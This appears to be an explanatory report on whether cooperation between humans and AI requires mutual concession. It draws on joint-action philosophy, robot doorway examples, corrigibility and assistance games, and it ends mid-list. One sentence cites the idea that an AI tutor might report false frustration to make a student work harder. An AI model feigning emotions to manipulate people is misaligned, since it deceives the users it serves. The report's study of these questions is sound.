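# Mutual concession as a requirement for genuine human-AI cooperation

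## What is mutual concession, and how does it differ from compliance?

Mutual concession occurs when, during a shared activity, each party accepts a somewhat worse result for itself so that the other does better, and each adjusts what it gives up to what the other is giving up. Two people carrying a table down a staircase do this when one takes the heavy end and the other walks backwards, more slowly than they would like. Philosophers who study shared activity, engineers who plan how robots move around people, and computer scientists who build software agents for teams have all worked on parts of the question of whether a machine can do the same.

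This report examines the claim that an AI system and a human cooperate only if each gives up some of their own objective in real time. On this view, a system that carries out instructions, however well, is only complying. The claim is strong because it requires both sides to lose something during the activity, so a bargain struck beforehand would not be enough.

A weaker version of the claim that cooperation requires mutual concession is over twenty years old. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argued that people who work together enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to keep the work coordinated. Typically, "one or more participants" relax their own shorter-term goals for the sake of longer-term ones, so a concession from one participant is enough. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004)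 came closer to the stronger claim in a companion chapter, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, where they wrote that the coordinating parties in general have to relax their dominant goals. But in the chapter's own example, one person makes nearly all the concessions. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. Alice drives more slowly than she otherwise would, stays behind knots of traffic and passes up a shorter route because it is complicated, while Bob gives up almost nothing. Most people would still say that the two of them are cooperating, which casts some doubt on the claim that both sides must concede.

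### Objective, concession, compliance, coordination, joint action

An objective is whatever a party is trying to get more of or less of, such as seconds of delay. A robot's designers usually write its objective down as a quantity for the robot to minimise or maximise. Others have to infer a person's objective from what the person says and does.

This report's working definition of concession is accepting a worse result on one's own objective than the best one the encounter allowed, so that the other party does better. Writers use the word in different ways. The philosopher Miki (2022), in *Concessive Joint Action*, for instance, uses it for going along with a partner who has departed from their original shared goal. In mutual concession, both parties concede during the activity, and each adjusts to what the other gives up.

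Compliance means doing what an order or a fixed rule says, whatever the partner does in return. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe a pure form of it, "policies" that let people regulate the components of an automated system without needing those components to cooperate. Compliance can overlap with concession, since someone who obeys an order may accept a worse result for themselves and leave the other party better off. Miki points out that a subordinate acting together with a boss has an incentive to concede even when she would rather not, and an onlooker might struggle to tell whether she is conceding or complying. Mutual concession differs in that each party responds to what the other gives. A rule-follower gives the same amount whether the partner gives a lot or nothing, so two parties who each follow a fixed rule are not making mutual concessions, even if both lose by it.

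Coordination means fitting actions together so that they do not clash, whether or not anyone gives anything up. The usual example is driving on the left, and the economists Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) use a version of it in *Teaming Up with AI* to distinguish coordination from cooperation. Drivers coordinate by settling on a side of the road, and they cooperate by keeping to it even when crossing over would get them past the traffic. The paper adopts Malone and Crowston's 1990 definition of coordination, which is roughly managing interdependencies between activities. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues had already objected that a closely related definition leaves out settling conflicts between goals. That omission is useful here, because concession arises when goals conflict.

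Joint action is something two or more agents do together, such as carrying a table. Philosophers disagree about exactly what it requires, but two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not performing a duet. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues conclude from this example that each party's actions must depend in some significant way on the other's.

### A robot and a person at a doorway

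Suppose a robot and a person reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides at the same time. Each wants to get through with as little delay as possible. The numbers are invented, and each pair gives the robot's delay in seconds, then the person's.

| What happens | Delay (robot, person) | Total | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both push on | (10, 10) | 20 | Nobody |
| Robot waits | (4, 0) | 4 | Robot, 4 seconds |
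| Person waits | (0, 6) | 6 | Person, 6 seconds |
| Both slow and turn | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | Both, 1.5 seconds each |

The best outcome for either party is no delay, so the size of a party's concession is the delay it accepts. The top row is an exception. Both parties get stuck and lose ten seconds there, but neither has conceded anything, because neither took the loss to help the other.

Slowing and turning saves one party more time than the other loses. Compared with the robot's best outcome, in which the person waits, it delays the robot by 1.5 seconds and saves the person 4.5. Compared with the person's best outcome, in which the robot waits, it delays the person by 1.5 seconds and saves the robot 2.5.

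A robot that always waits is easy to build and close to many people's first idea of a considerate machine, but it leaves the pair worse off than if both gave way. The robot loses 4 seconds at every doorway, or 400 seconds over a hundred doorways, while the person loses none. If both slowed and turned instead, each would lose 150 seconds, for a total of 300. And because waiting is a fixed rule, the robot keeps waiting when the person politely steps back to let it through, so neither moves.

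The person, however, is better off with the robot that always waits, losing 0 seconds instead of 1.5. Mutual concession saves time overall only if the robot's time counts. It often does, because someone is waiting for what the robot is carrying. But anyone who recommends mutual concession for its efficiency needs to explain who benefits from the time the robot saves.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, an online essay on bargaining, calls an agent "exploitable" if it accepts outcomes in which it does worse than some result taken as fair while the other party does better. This is the problem with always waiting. If the fair result is (1.5, 1.5), a robot that settles for (4, 0) can be exploited by anyone who learns to walk straight at it. It is less clear whether this matters for a robot than for a person, and the answer again depends on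 who bears the delay.

If the robot and the person take turns waiting at doorways, the average delay is 2 seconds for the robot and 3 for the person. This is fairer than having the robot always wait, but both do worse than they would by slowing and turning every time. Adjusting within each encounter therefore works better here than trading favours across encounters, though it depends on there being a middle course, which some conflicts don't have.

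A concession can also be measured as a proportion rather than in raw seconds, as the philosopher David Gauthier proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explain that a party's relative concession is the share it gives up of the distance between its ideal payoff and what it gets if there is no agreement. Gauthier's solution is the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. At the doorway, no agreement means that both push on, so the distance is 10 seconds for each party. The largest relative concession is 0.4 if the robot waits, 0.6 if the person waits and 0.15 if both slow and turn, so slowing and turning is again the best of these four outcomes. If a standoff instead delays the robot by 40 seconds, perhaps because it has to stop and plan a new route, waiting gives up only a tenth of the robot's distance. Slowing and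 turning still gives up 0.15 of the person's, so the solution switches to having the robot wait. A case for mutual concession can therefore become a case for one-sided concession when concessions are measured as proportions and a standoff delays one party more than the other.

### The same movement from different objectives

Whether a robot has conceded anything depends on what it was minimising, and this difficulty runs through the whole subject. So far, the robot at the doorway has been minimising its own delay. Suppose its designers had told it to minimise the total delay of both parties instead. It would compare totals of 20, 4, 6 and 3 seconds, expect the person to turn if it turned, and therefore slow and turn. An observer in the corridor would see it follow the same path at the same speed as before. But this robot would have conceded nothing, because it would have achieved the lowest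 total delay the encounter allowed, 3 seconds.

The robot that always waits can also be read in a second way. If its designers told it to minimise the person's delay and ignore its own, then waiting is its best outcome, and the 4-second delay doesn't count as a loss under its objective. Research on assistance games, in which the machine's reward is the human's own reward, starts from roughly this kind of objective.

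Would more observation help? To some extent. Change the delays so that waiting costs the robot only 2 seconds, and the robot that minimises the total switches to waiting, since 2 is less than 3. A robot that always met the person halfway would still slow and turn. By varying the costs, an experimenter can work out how much weight a robot puts on each party's time. What the experimenter cannot work out this way is whether an equal weight on the person's time belongs to the robot's objective or is a concession from an objective that covers only the robot's time. Those two robots act alike in every doorway anyone could build. To tell them apart one has to look at how the designers set the system up, and for a system that learned its behaviour from data, even that may not settle it. (People raise the same puzzle. Some of them like holding doors open.)

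Robotics has cases of giving way without concession. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) considers a person and a robot with different goals, such as which of two bottles to pick up, where the robot has information that one bottle is the better choice. Disagreement delays the task, and if the person will not adapt, the robot can finish only by following the person's goal. A robot that optimises only completion time will therefore give in, because insisting would take longer. "Adaptation" in such work is thus a broader term than concession. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gets a robot to adapt by having it maximise an initially unknown human reward function, which leaves it no separate stake to give up. To get mutual adaptation, the robot also models how the person adapts and changes its own actions accordingly. Both sides adjust,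 but neither has necessarily accepted a loss for the other's sake.

A robot can have a separate objective if someone specifies one. In a cooking task in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025), the robot and the human follow recipes that no single soup can satisfy. A tunable threshold controls how lenient the robot is when the human does not go along with it. Raising the threshold gets the human's recipe delivered more often and the robot's less often, and at 0.07 each recipe is delivered about half the time. The robot's loss is real by the definition above, since every soup made to the human's recipe fails the robot's. There is no middle course, so the best the two can do is take turns. But because the experimenters chose the threshold, one could describe the robot either as conceding half the soups or as executing a policy that someone tuned until the split was even.

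Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, think this kind of double reading is common in research on multi-agent systems. They compare it to the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck depending on the viewer. Agents optimised purely for a shared score coordinate well, so observers call it cooperation and can then easily credit the agents with good intentions. Nandi and Eliott ask what separates cooperation from sacrifice or simple compliance, and deliberately leave the question open. The doorway example suggests that, at least for concession, we can't answer it by looking only at behaviour.

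### Necessary, possible, desirable

Arguments about mutual concession tend to conflate three questions: whether cooperation requires it, whether machines are capable of it, and whether it is desirable for them to do it. Answering one does not settle the others. Machines might be able to concede even if cooperation does not require it, or concession might be essential to cooperation but still be a bad thing to build into a machine.

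Whether cooperation requires mutual concession depends heavily on what cooperation means, and most definitions used by AI researchers do not mention giving anything up. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, treat cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. They count situations of pure common interest as opportunities for cooperation, and because whatever is better for one party in these situations is better for the other, neither has anything to concede. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, define cooperation as the negotiation process through which a society selects good equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour) and avoids harmful ones, a process that can include competition between individuals. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen come closest to requiring concession, since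 for them cooperating means putting a common goal ahead of one's personal interests. But their remedy is to pay people, or AI agents, according to results, and a worker whose contract makes effort the most profitable choice is no longer giving anything up.

None of these definitions requires both sides to lose something. A defender of the claim can reply that the definitions describe cooperation in a loose sense and that genuine cooperation is more demanding. The defender then needs a way to identify genuine cooperation without assuming that it requires mutual concession. Otherwise, the claim is true only because the defender has defined genuine cooperation that way.

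Whether a machine can make mutual concessions is partly an engineering question. It has to notice what its partner is giving up and adjust in time, and it needs an objective of its own that it can fall short of. Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation existing or on the horizon could enter fully into the compacts that people make with each other. They imagined that agents might one day manage a limited version, as a young child or a novice does. AI systems have changed greatly since then, so their judgment is only a starting point.

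Whether mutual concession is desirable is a question of AI safety. The article that introduced the Basic Compact also held that agents must conform to their operators' needs and that operators should not have to adapt to the agents, which is nearly the opposite of mutual concession. A machine that can concede has interests that conflict with those of the person it is working with, and many people would prefer that it had no such interests.

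Safety researchers have a related requirement called corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A system's principals are the people or bodies whose instructions it is supposed to follow, and the person at the doorway may well not be one of them. A hospital's delivery robot answers to the hospital, and a visitor coming the other way is a bystander, someone the robot affects but who has no authority over it. Under Carey and Everitt's description, corrigibility gives the robot no reason to slow down for that visitor unless the hospital tells it to, so some would extend the idea to cover yielding to the people nearby.

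## Does philosophy make concession a condition of acting together?

Philosophers have been asking since the 1980s what separates two people who act together from two people who happen to act side by side. None of the best-known accounts lists giving something up as a condition of acting together. Some of their conditions come close to requiring it, though, and one philosopher has described a class of joint actions in which people give way.

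### Bratman's conditions

The usual starting point is Michael Bratman's *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992, reprinted 1999). Its examples are mostly small, such as singing a duet, painting a house or taking a trip. Two people could paint the same house without cooperating if neither knew of the other's efforts, or if both knew and neither cared. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, identifies the three features that Bratman thinks cooperation adds: the partners respond to each other's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Bratman also wants their subplans, which are each partner's more detailed plans for carrying out the shared one, to mesh. Blomberg (2021) explains in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body* that subplans mesh if it is possible to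 carry them all out.

Mutual concession depends on mutual responsiveness, but two people can respond closely to each other without either giving anything up. A cellist who listens to the viola player and adjusts her timing, for example, is getting what she wants, because she wants the quartet to play together.

Commitment to the joint activity seems to demand more because it closes off other options, but giving up those options is not in itself a concession to a partner. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, a restatement written about thirty years later, Bratman gives the example of a plan to visit a sister in Boston, which rules out buying a ticket to Paris. The traveller in that example is planning alone, and the commitment would rule out Paris for a pair in the same way. The pressure to stick to the plan comes from norms of consistency and coherence that apply to anyone who makes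 plans.

In the later version, each partner's intention also lasts only as long as the other's does, and Bratman suggests several possible reasons for this. The trip may be no fun alone, each may need the other's help to board the plane, or the two may have exchanged promises. A thoroughly selfish traveller could have either of the first two reasons. The partners may also want the trip for different reasons, so they can care about quite different things without having to resolve those differences.

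Mutual support usually takes effort, but it need not involve concession. Suppose two people intend to travel to Boston together and one of them cannot manage the luggage. Bratman argues that the other is under rational pressure to help, because each intends the joint trip and it requires both of them to be on the plane. Helping is therefore a means to the helper's own end. The helper concedes nothing, because the joint trip was never possible without that help. If the partner could have managed alone and the helper lifted the bag out of kindness, that would be a concession, but Bratman's argument doesn't require it.

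A commitment to help also requires action only if something goes wrong. Bratman considered two singers who intend to perform a duet and fit their notes together, but who would not help each other if one of them stumbled. They sing together intentionally, but in Bratman's view this is not shared cooperative activity. Hoffman reports that Bratman weakened the demand for mutual support to "minimally cooperative stability", a commitment to help in at least some relevant circumstance. Two singers who never falter could meet that condition for their whole careers without ever helping each other.

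Meshing subplans are the most promising place to look for concession. Suppose two people each intend that they paint the house together, but one plans to paint it yellow and the other blue. To make their plans mesh, one of them could give in, or they could settle on green and both be a little disappointed. But their plans could also come to mesh without any concession, for example if one learns that the blue paint peels and no longer wants it. And if both had wanted yellow from the start, their plans would already have meshed. Meshing requires only that people end up with compatible plans, and concession is one of several ways that can happen.

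People usually settle on partial plans and leave the details for later. Bratman expects conflict over those details, and one of the roles he gives shared intention is to provide a framework for bargaining over them. In a long project, that bargaining will probably involve some giving way, but the framework does not require both sides to end up with less than they wanted.

In 1993 Bratman offered a set of conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for shared intention, but by 1997 he had dropped the claim of necessity. His later work follows what he calls a "strategy of sufficiency", in which meeting the conditions is enough for acting together but may not be required. So even if one of the conditions did entail a loss, it would not follow that cooperation requires one.

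### Gilbert's joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that Bratman's construction does not bind the partners to each other. Gilbert argues that people who go for a walk together have a joint commitment to a goal "as a body", meaning that they are to act, as far as they can, like a single agent with that goal. Gilbert's *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* presents the disagreement as a choice between two suppliers. A buyer wants human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. The Bratman firm offers creatures with interlocking personal intentions, and the buyer worries that one of them might change its mind and quit. The Gilbert firm's creatures cannot cancel a joint commitment alone. If one of them puts down its end of the table, the other has the standing to demand that it carry on and to rebuke it for stopping. Gilbert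 insists that these obligations exist because the parties imposed the commitment on themselves together, and that they are not moral obligations.

Each party owes conformity to the shared goal, and how much it owes does not depend on what its partner gives up. Two people who would love to carry the table owe each other as much as two who would hate it. So although a party that would rather stop has to keep going, this is not a demand for concession. Keeping a joint commitment is in this respect closer to compliance than to mutual concession, although here the people who follow the rule also made it.

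Gilbert treats the fairness of the result as separate from whether people acted together. Suppose five people hunt a stag together, and one of them then hands out the meat, giving everyone except one hunter a large piece. Gilbert agrees that the hunter left out may sense that something is wrong. But the wrong is unfairness, a moral concept that Gilbert does not count as part of shared agency, so the five still hunted together. A joint commitment can therefore remain in force while one party bears nearly all the losses.

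Joint commitment bears more directly on concession when someone wants to change the plan. Gilbert's earlier paper *Shared intention and personal intentions* includes a "concurrence" criterion, roughly that one party cannot change or drop a shared intention unless the others agree. If one of two people walking together wants to go home, either she keeps walking or her companion agrees to let her stop, and either may be a concession. Gilbert's theory requires her to ask her companion, but it does not settle whether the companion should agree.

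Bratman replies that Gilbert confuses what acting together is with what people who act together normally owe each other. The members of a string quartet might all admire Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and announce before they start that they have no obligations to one another. They could still play with all the mutual responsiveness that a quartet needs. Bratman's *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* adds the case of Marta and José, who insincerely agree to walk to the bank, each intending not to keep walking. Gilbert holds that they have a collective goal, but Bratman thinks they lack even a shared intention. The case also poses a problem for deriving concession from obligation. If a sense of duty did take Marta and José all the way to the bank, both would be worse off, because neither wanted to go.

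### Miki's concessive joint action

In Miki's main example the goal itself changes, whereas in the cases so far the partners argued, at most, about how to reach it. A suggests a walk in the park and B agrees. On the way A goes into an accessories shop to buy earrings, and B objects but waits. Then A stops at a bakery, and B objects but gives in again. B then demands a turn to shop, and A protests but goes along with it. Hours later they are both carrying bags and too tired for the park, and they agree that shopping was enough for one day.

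According to Miki, A and B have shopped together, even though the goal they shared when they set out was a walk. The example counts against what Miki calls the correspondence condition, the assumption that people complete a joint action by achieving the goal they shared when they started it. Miki finds this assumption in Gilbert and other leading theorists, including John Searle and Raimo Tuomela, and argues that even critics who want a minimal account of joint action do not question it. Bratman noticed possible exceptions but set the issue aside.

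An obvious objection is that there were two joint actions, a walk that failed and a shopping trip that replaced it. Miki replies that B still had a right to complain about the walk while A was choosing earrings, and that this right is hard to explain if the walk was already over. This reply is not conclusive, because someone whose friend fails to turn up for dinner also has a right to complain, even though no dinner is in progress. Miki's stronger reply is that A and B gave up on the park only after they had done the shopping, so there was no point in the afternoon when one activity stopped and the other began.

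B's complaint about the bakery makes little sense if A and B only ever shared a vague goal, such as spending the afternoon together, and kept changing their minds about how to do it. A bakery would have served that goal as well as a park.

Miki's second example comes closer to mutual concession. An office worker finds a desk blocking the exit and wants to move it one metre. A woman from a neighbouring office mistakes it for a desk she is expecting and wants it carried five metres to her office. They have no language in common. The office worker stops after one metre, but the woman slaps the desk angrily and they carry on. At three metres the office worker has had enough, and this time the woman gives up. Each has ended up two metres from what they wanted, and each adjusted to the other along the way. Their motives are less clear, and Miki suggests that the woman may have stopped because the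 desk seemed near enough to her office.

Miki proposes the "Two-Stage Process Thesis" to cover both cases. According to this thesis, people begin a joint action by sharing some goal, and what they have done together depends on the goal they share and achieve at the end. In concessive joint action, these two goals differ. In the desk case, the initial goal is merely broader than the final one, since both people wanted to carry the desk and disagreed only about how far.

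Miki claims that concession is possible in any joint action that lasts long enough for one person to deviate and another to go along with it, but not that joint action requires concession. When the initial and final goals are the same, the joint action is non-concessive. Two friends who set out for the park and walk in it, for example, have still fully acted together.

Miki also does not claim that concession makes an activity better. Miki suggests that some harassment and oppression may take this form, and that others may then blame the person who gave in for what she joined reluctantly. Miki offers the thesis as a starting point and leaves open how a joint action changes its identity and what stays the same when it does.

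### Salomone-Sehr's cooperation without shared intentions

Bratman, Gilbert and Miki all begin with a goal or intention that the participants share. In *Cooperation*, Salomone-Sehr argues that a shared intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

In the first half of the argument, Salomone-Sehr argues that workers on a large firm's assembly line can cooperate with each other and with their boss without caring about the firm's profits or knowing how their own task fits into the whole. Their cooperation also doesn't require the firm, as a group, to have an intention of its own. In an old-fashioned firm where the director makes every decision alone, the plan is only the director's, but the workers still cooperate.

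In the second example, Claude is on a climbing wall when his friend Dominique, who wants to practise her teaching, starts telling him which holds to grab. He would prefer to be left alone, but he doesn't want to upset her and knows she will soon go off to do her own workout, so he follows her instructions. Salomone-Sehr thinks they are cooperating, even though only Dominique intends the lesson.

Both examples count against the view that someone who carries out instructions is only complying. The worker on the assembly line does what the supervisor says, and on Salomone-Sehr's account this can be a way of cooperating. Claude gives up a quiet climb for Dominique's sake, but Dominique gives up nothing in return and may not realise that Claude has made a concession.

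For the other half of the argument, Salomone-Sehr uses the example of two footballers, Azealia and Bryn. They can score by sharing the effort and applause equally, or by letting one of them do more and take most of the credit. If both try to outshine the other, they won't score. Bryn tries to outshine Azealia. Azealia knows that her own competitiveness could spoil the goal, so she makes being outshone part of her plan. The two now share an intention to score by way of Bryn outshining Azealia. But Salomone-Sehr denies that they are cooperating under that description, because Bryn is taking advantage of her teammate. If Bryn had threatened Azealia beforehand, the activity would not be cooperative under any description. Azealia does make a concession, but Bryn exploits it, so concession cannot be enough to make an activity cooperative.

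Salomone-Sehr concludes that people cooperate if and only if their activities interlock in the service of a common purpose and no participant undermines another's agency, for example by coercion or exploitation. Neither condition requires anyone to accept a loss.

This may be too weak, since it seems to count commuters who weave around each other in a crowded subway station as cooperating. Bratman uses a very similar case, strangers who walk alongside each other without colliding, as an example of people not acting together. Salomone-Sehr accepts the result and points out that station staff might well thank orderly commuters for their cooperation. Others may want to add a willingness to help. Salomone-Sehr answers with a singing competition in which rivals perform duets and the judges score each singer individually on staying in unison. The rivals have no desire to help each other and arguably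 no reason to, but they are surely cooperating while they sing.

Bratman's singers who would not help each other are in much the same position, but the verdict on them was the opposite. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in a chapter of Fiebich's collection *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (2020), agrees with Salomone-Sehr about such singers but insists that cooperation needs a shared intention. Ludwig starts from full cooperation, which combines a shared intention, an absence of conflict, a willingness to help and full effort, and argues that only the shared intention is necessary for cooperation. Workers who stage a slowdown, for instance, withhold effort but still cooperate with management to some degree. Ludwig's list counts against the idea that concession is what makes cooperation genuine, because if full cooperation means an absence of conflict, partners who cooperate fully have the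 least to concede.

They disagree about coercion too. Ludwig thinks that people can cooperate under coercion. Blomberg excludes only brute force, such as dragging someone to a broken oven door and handcuffing them there to hold it shut while dinner cooks. He thinks a threat that changes someone's incentives can still lead to a cooperative intention. Salomone-Sehr excludes much more coercion than Blomberg does. That seems more useful for understanding concession, because otherwise a partner who gives way under threat is just as cooperative as one who gives way freely.

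This dispute is partly about words. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Joint Action* quote Bratman's admission that the boundary between shared intentional activity and shared cooperative activity involves "a bit of linguistic legislation". So a fair test of whether cooperation requires concession should not depend on where Bratman draws that boundary.

### Partners with identical aims

Suppose two sisters both want their house painted yellow. They enjoy the work equally, and neither minds who does which wall. They respond to each other, help each other when needed, and would each be annoyed if the other wandered off. They satisfy Bratman's conditions and Salomone-Sehr's, and they could also have a joint commitment of Gilbert's kind. Neither gives anything up. It would be very odd to say that they aren't cooperating, and if they are, then cooperation does not require concession, let alone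 mutual concession.

A defender of the claim can reply that a shared aim never settles everything. Bratman's point that plans are partial supports this reply. The sisters still have to decide whether to start at the front or the back, and whether to use rollers or brushes. They have to settle whose way prevails, and the one who gives way has conceded something.

But people can settle a question without anyone losing by it. If neither sister cares where they start, they only need to coordinate by picking a side of the house. If they disagree about whether brushes give a longer-lasting finish, their disagreement is factual. One may persuade the other, who then loses nothing by her own standards. Or one may go along unpersuaded to get on with the job. This is not a concession either, because if she was right, both get a worse wall and neither gains. So when partners' aims really are identical,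 concession is both unnecessary and impossible.

The reply therefore works only if the sisters' aims differ, perhaps because one finds rollers tiring or because each likes to get her own way. Most people's aims do differ most of the time, so cases like the sisters' may be fairly rare over a whole project, though they are probably common over a few minutes. But the defender has then replaced a claim about what cooperation is with one about what people are usually like.

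Even when aims do differ, the argument shows only that at least one partner must concede, not that both must. Suppose one singer wants to take a duet at 100 beats a minute and the other at 120. Whatever tempo they choose, at least one of them will not get her first choice. At 120 only the first singer gives anything up, while at 110 both do. To show that both must concede, one would need to add that partners always meet somewhere in the middle or take turns, and none of these philosophers argues for that.

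Some definitions of cooperation give the claim more support. Butterfill quotes the biologist Martin Nowak, who defines a cooperator as someone who "pays a cost" so that another individual receives a benefit. Under this definition, only one party has to lose something, and Butterfill is tempted to call this behavior helping instead of cooperating.

Butterfill himself proposes that actions are cooperative to the extent that each person chooses them with a view to the costs and prospects of everyone's actions taken together. For example, two economists married to each other both try to keep the couple's total costs down. After they divorce, each considers only their own costs. They still do things together that benefit them both, but they cooperate less. On a smaller scale, someone passing a book may hold it awkwardly so that the other person can take it easily and the whole movement goes more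 smoothly.

The more fully two people cooperate in Butterfill's sense, the fewer separate objectives there are for either to give up. The married economists are equally happy to let one of them do all the hard work whenever that lowers the total. Neither concedes anything by taking on a larger share, even when it looks like a concession, as taking the awkward grip does. The same is true of the robot that minimised total delay at the doorway.

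A weaker claim is that partners must be ready to concede if their aims diverge. The sisters fit this claim, since they concede nothing but presumably would if one of them stopped liking yellow. The rivals in the singing competition may not fit it, because Salomone-Sehr counts them as cooperating even though they may be unwilling to give each other anything. So readiness to concede isn't a condition of cooperation in the broadest sense.

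Concession is more plausibly a condition of the richer kind of cooperation Bratman described. Readiness to help doesn't imply readiness to concede, since a traveller might carry a companion's bags all day and still refuse to take any flight but the one he chose. The intention that subplans mesh comes closer to requiring concession. If the two people who want the house yellow and blue cannot persuade each other, and neither will give way for any reason, each can hold out for a while in the hope that the other will move. But once both know that neither ever will, they cannot coherently go on intending to paint the house together with plans that mesh. So when partners want different things and persuasion has failed, a shared cooperative activity can continue only if at least one of them is ready to give way on something.

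That falls well short of requiring readiness from both partners. The best reason to require it from both is that a partner who lacks it can exploit one who has it. Dominique does no great harm by being oblivious, because she asks for little and soon loses interest. But Bryn takes advantage of Azealia's willingness to give way, and on Salomone-Sehr's account that is enough to stop them from cooperating. Readiness on both sides is therefore better understood as a protection against exploitation than as part of what cooperation is. It makes sense only if each partner has something of their own to lose, and it is far from obvious that a machine does.

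## Does an AI system have an objective of its own to give up?

When a hospital robot waits for a visitor, it delivers its parcel later than it could have. Whether the delay is a loss for the robot depends on what makes an objective the robot's own. Some philosophers think the machine must have interests that it could care about, while others think it only has to pursue a goal, wherever the goal came from. One influential proposal in AI safety research is to build machines with no separate objective.

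### Interests and goals

In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) divide human-machine interaction into four types. They mainly ask whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether people have fully anticipated what it will do.

| Type | Goal | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Separate goals | People predict all or part of it |
| Collaboration | Shared, and set by the human | People anticipate and program all of it |
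| Cooperation | Shared, and set by the human | It goes beyond what people anticipated |
| Social partnership | Can take any of these forms | Depends on what kind of beings the parties are |

The machine pursues a separate goal only in coordination, which Schmidt and Loidolt count as partnership in a merely trivial sense. In what they call cooperation, the human has set the goal for both parties, so the machine has no separate goal to give up.

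Their example of coordination is a virus scanner that runs only while at least half of a computer's memory is free. When the user needs the full capacity, the scanner pauses or scans only for dangerous malware. When it finds something suspicious, it can prompt the user to free some memory. The user is trading off two of their own aims, speed and a clean computer, even though the arrangement resembles mutual concession on a small scale. When the scanner pauses, the user gets more speed now but a greater risk of a virus.

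Their imagined example of cooperation looks like a clash of wills between scientists on Earth and a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. The rover keeps taking winding routes through the shade. When the scientists try to steer it into the sun, it warns that this route is not optimal, and they let it carry on. Months later they discover energy fields and realise that the shaded routes were saving power. The scientists gave way but conceded nothing, because they had wanted the rover to save power all along and had only been wrong about how.

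Schmidt and Loidolt set a much higher standard for social partnership. They argue that others must be able to treat a partner as an end in itself, and that a human's attitude alone cannot give a machine that status. In their view, a truly shared intention requires agents with genuine interests in reaching the goal, and they doubt that anything without consciousness could qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) similarly conclude that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fail the conditions that embodied theories of mind set for autonomous agency, partly because a language model is not the product of its own activity.

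If concession requires genuine interests of this kind, a machine without consciousness can't concede anything. But the working definition of concession requires only an objective and a result that falls short of it. A firm can concede ground in a negotiation without feeling the loss itself, though its owners do. This raises the question of who, if anyone, ends up worse off when a machine gives way.

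*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It assumes that current and near-future AI systems have no welfare, and so no need for rest or comfort, but argues that an AI partner can have "goal-dependent stakes" because designers can program it to seek certain outcomes together with a user. For example, an AI supervisor might have the goal of maximising workers' productivity while keeping them satisfied. In a sense, both worker and supervisor then have a stake in how the work goes, although the supervisor's is purely instrumental and reflects what the employer wants.

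Suppose this supervisor lets a tired worker go home early. Its productivity score falls and its satisfaction score rises, so whether it has lost anything overall depends on how the employer weighted the two scores. Even if the software expresses regret about the lost afternoon, that doesn't show whether it has lost anything. Earp and colleagues point out that an AI tutor could report growing frustration with a slow student simply because this makes the student work harder.

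### Joint action with an unequal partner

Strasser and Wilby argue in *The AI-Stance* that machines don't need interests of their own to act jointly with people, and they reject two common reasons for excluding machines from joint action. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that acting intentionally requires a web of connected beliefs and desires. Nobody can intend to pour coffee, for example, without believing that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a web, and that Davidson's sharp line between those who can act intentionally and those who can't would require every child to cross it suddenly. John Searle held that minds are biological. Strasser and Wilby answer that there may be ways to meet the conditions for agency other than the way living things do.

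Their alternative is a minimal kind of joint action that requires less of the machine than of the human. Strasser had already set out minimal conditions of agency and coordination for the artificial partner in *From tools to social agents*. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) consider whether future language models might be "junior participants" in such asymmetric joint actions.

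The minimal account allows machines to take part in joint action but gives them little to concede. Strasser and Wilby distinguish between finding good means to a fixed end and choosing or reconsidering the end itself. They think artificial systems can be expert at finding means but are "completely silent" about ends, which come from the designer or the user. One of their reasons was that reconsidering ends would require artificial general intelligence, which they thought unlikely to arrive soon. This reason is much weaker now than it was in 2023.

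Machines may have something to give up even if they do not choose their ends. A lawyer negotiating a settlement did not choose the client's aim but can still concede part of it. The loss from a machine's concession would likewise fall mostly on someone else.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that current AI systems do not meet Bratman's conditions for shared cooperative activity, because they do not form intentions about what "we" will do, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. But they do adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of a long exchange, which creates a "functional illusion" of a shared plan. Yao, whose subject is legal liability, worries that this illusion leads users to supervise the system less.

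This is a good reason to be cautious about the word "partner", but it does not rule out concession. Two strangers at a doorway can each give up a second for the other without a shared plan. To concede in this way, a machine only needs to respond to the other party and have an objective that it can achieve less fully.

### Assistance games

An assistance game removes the separate objective by design. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the model under the name in their title, usually shortened to CIRL. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and consists of:

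- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
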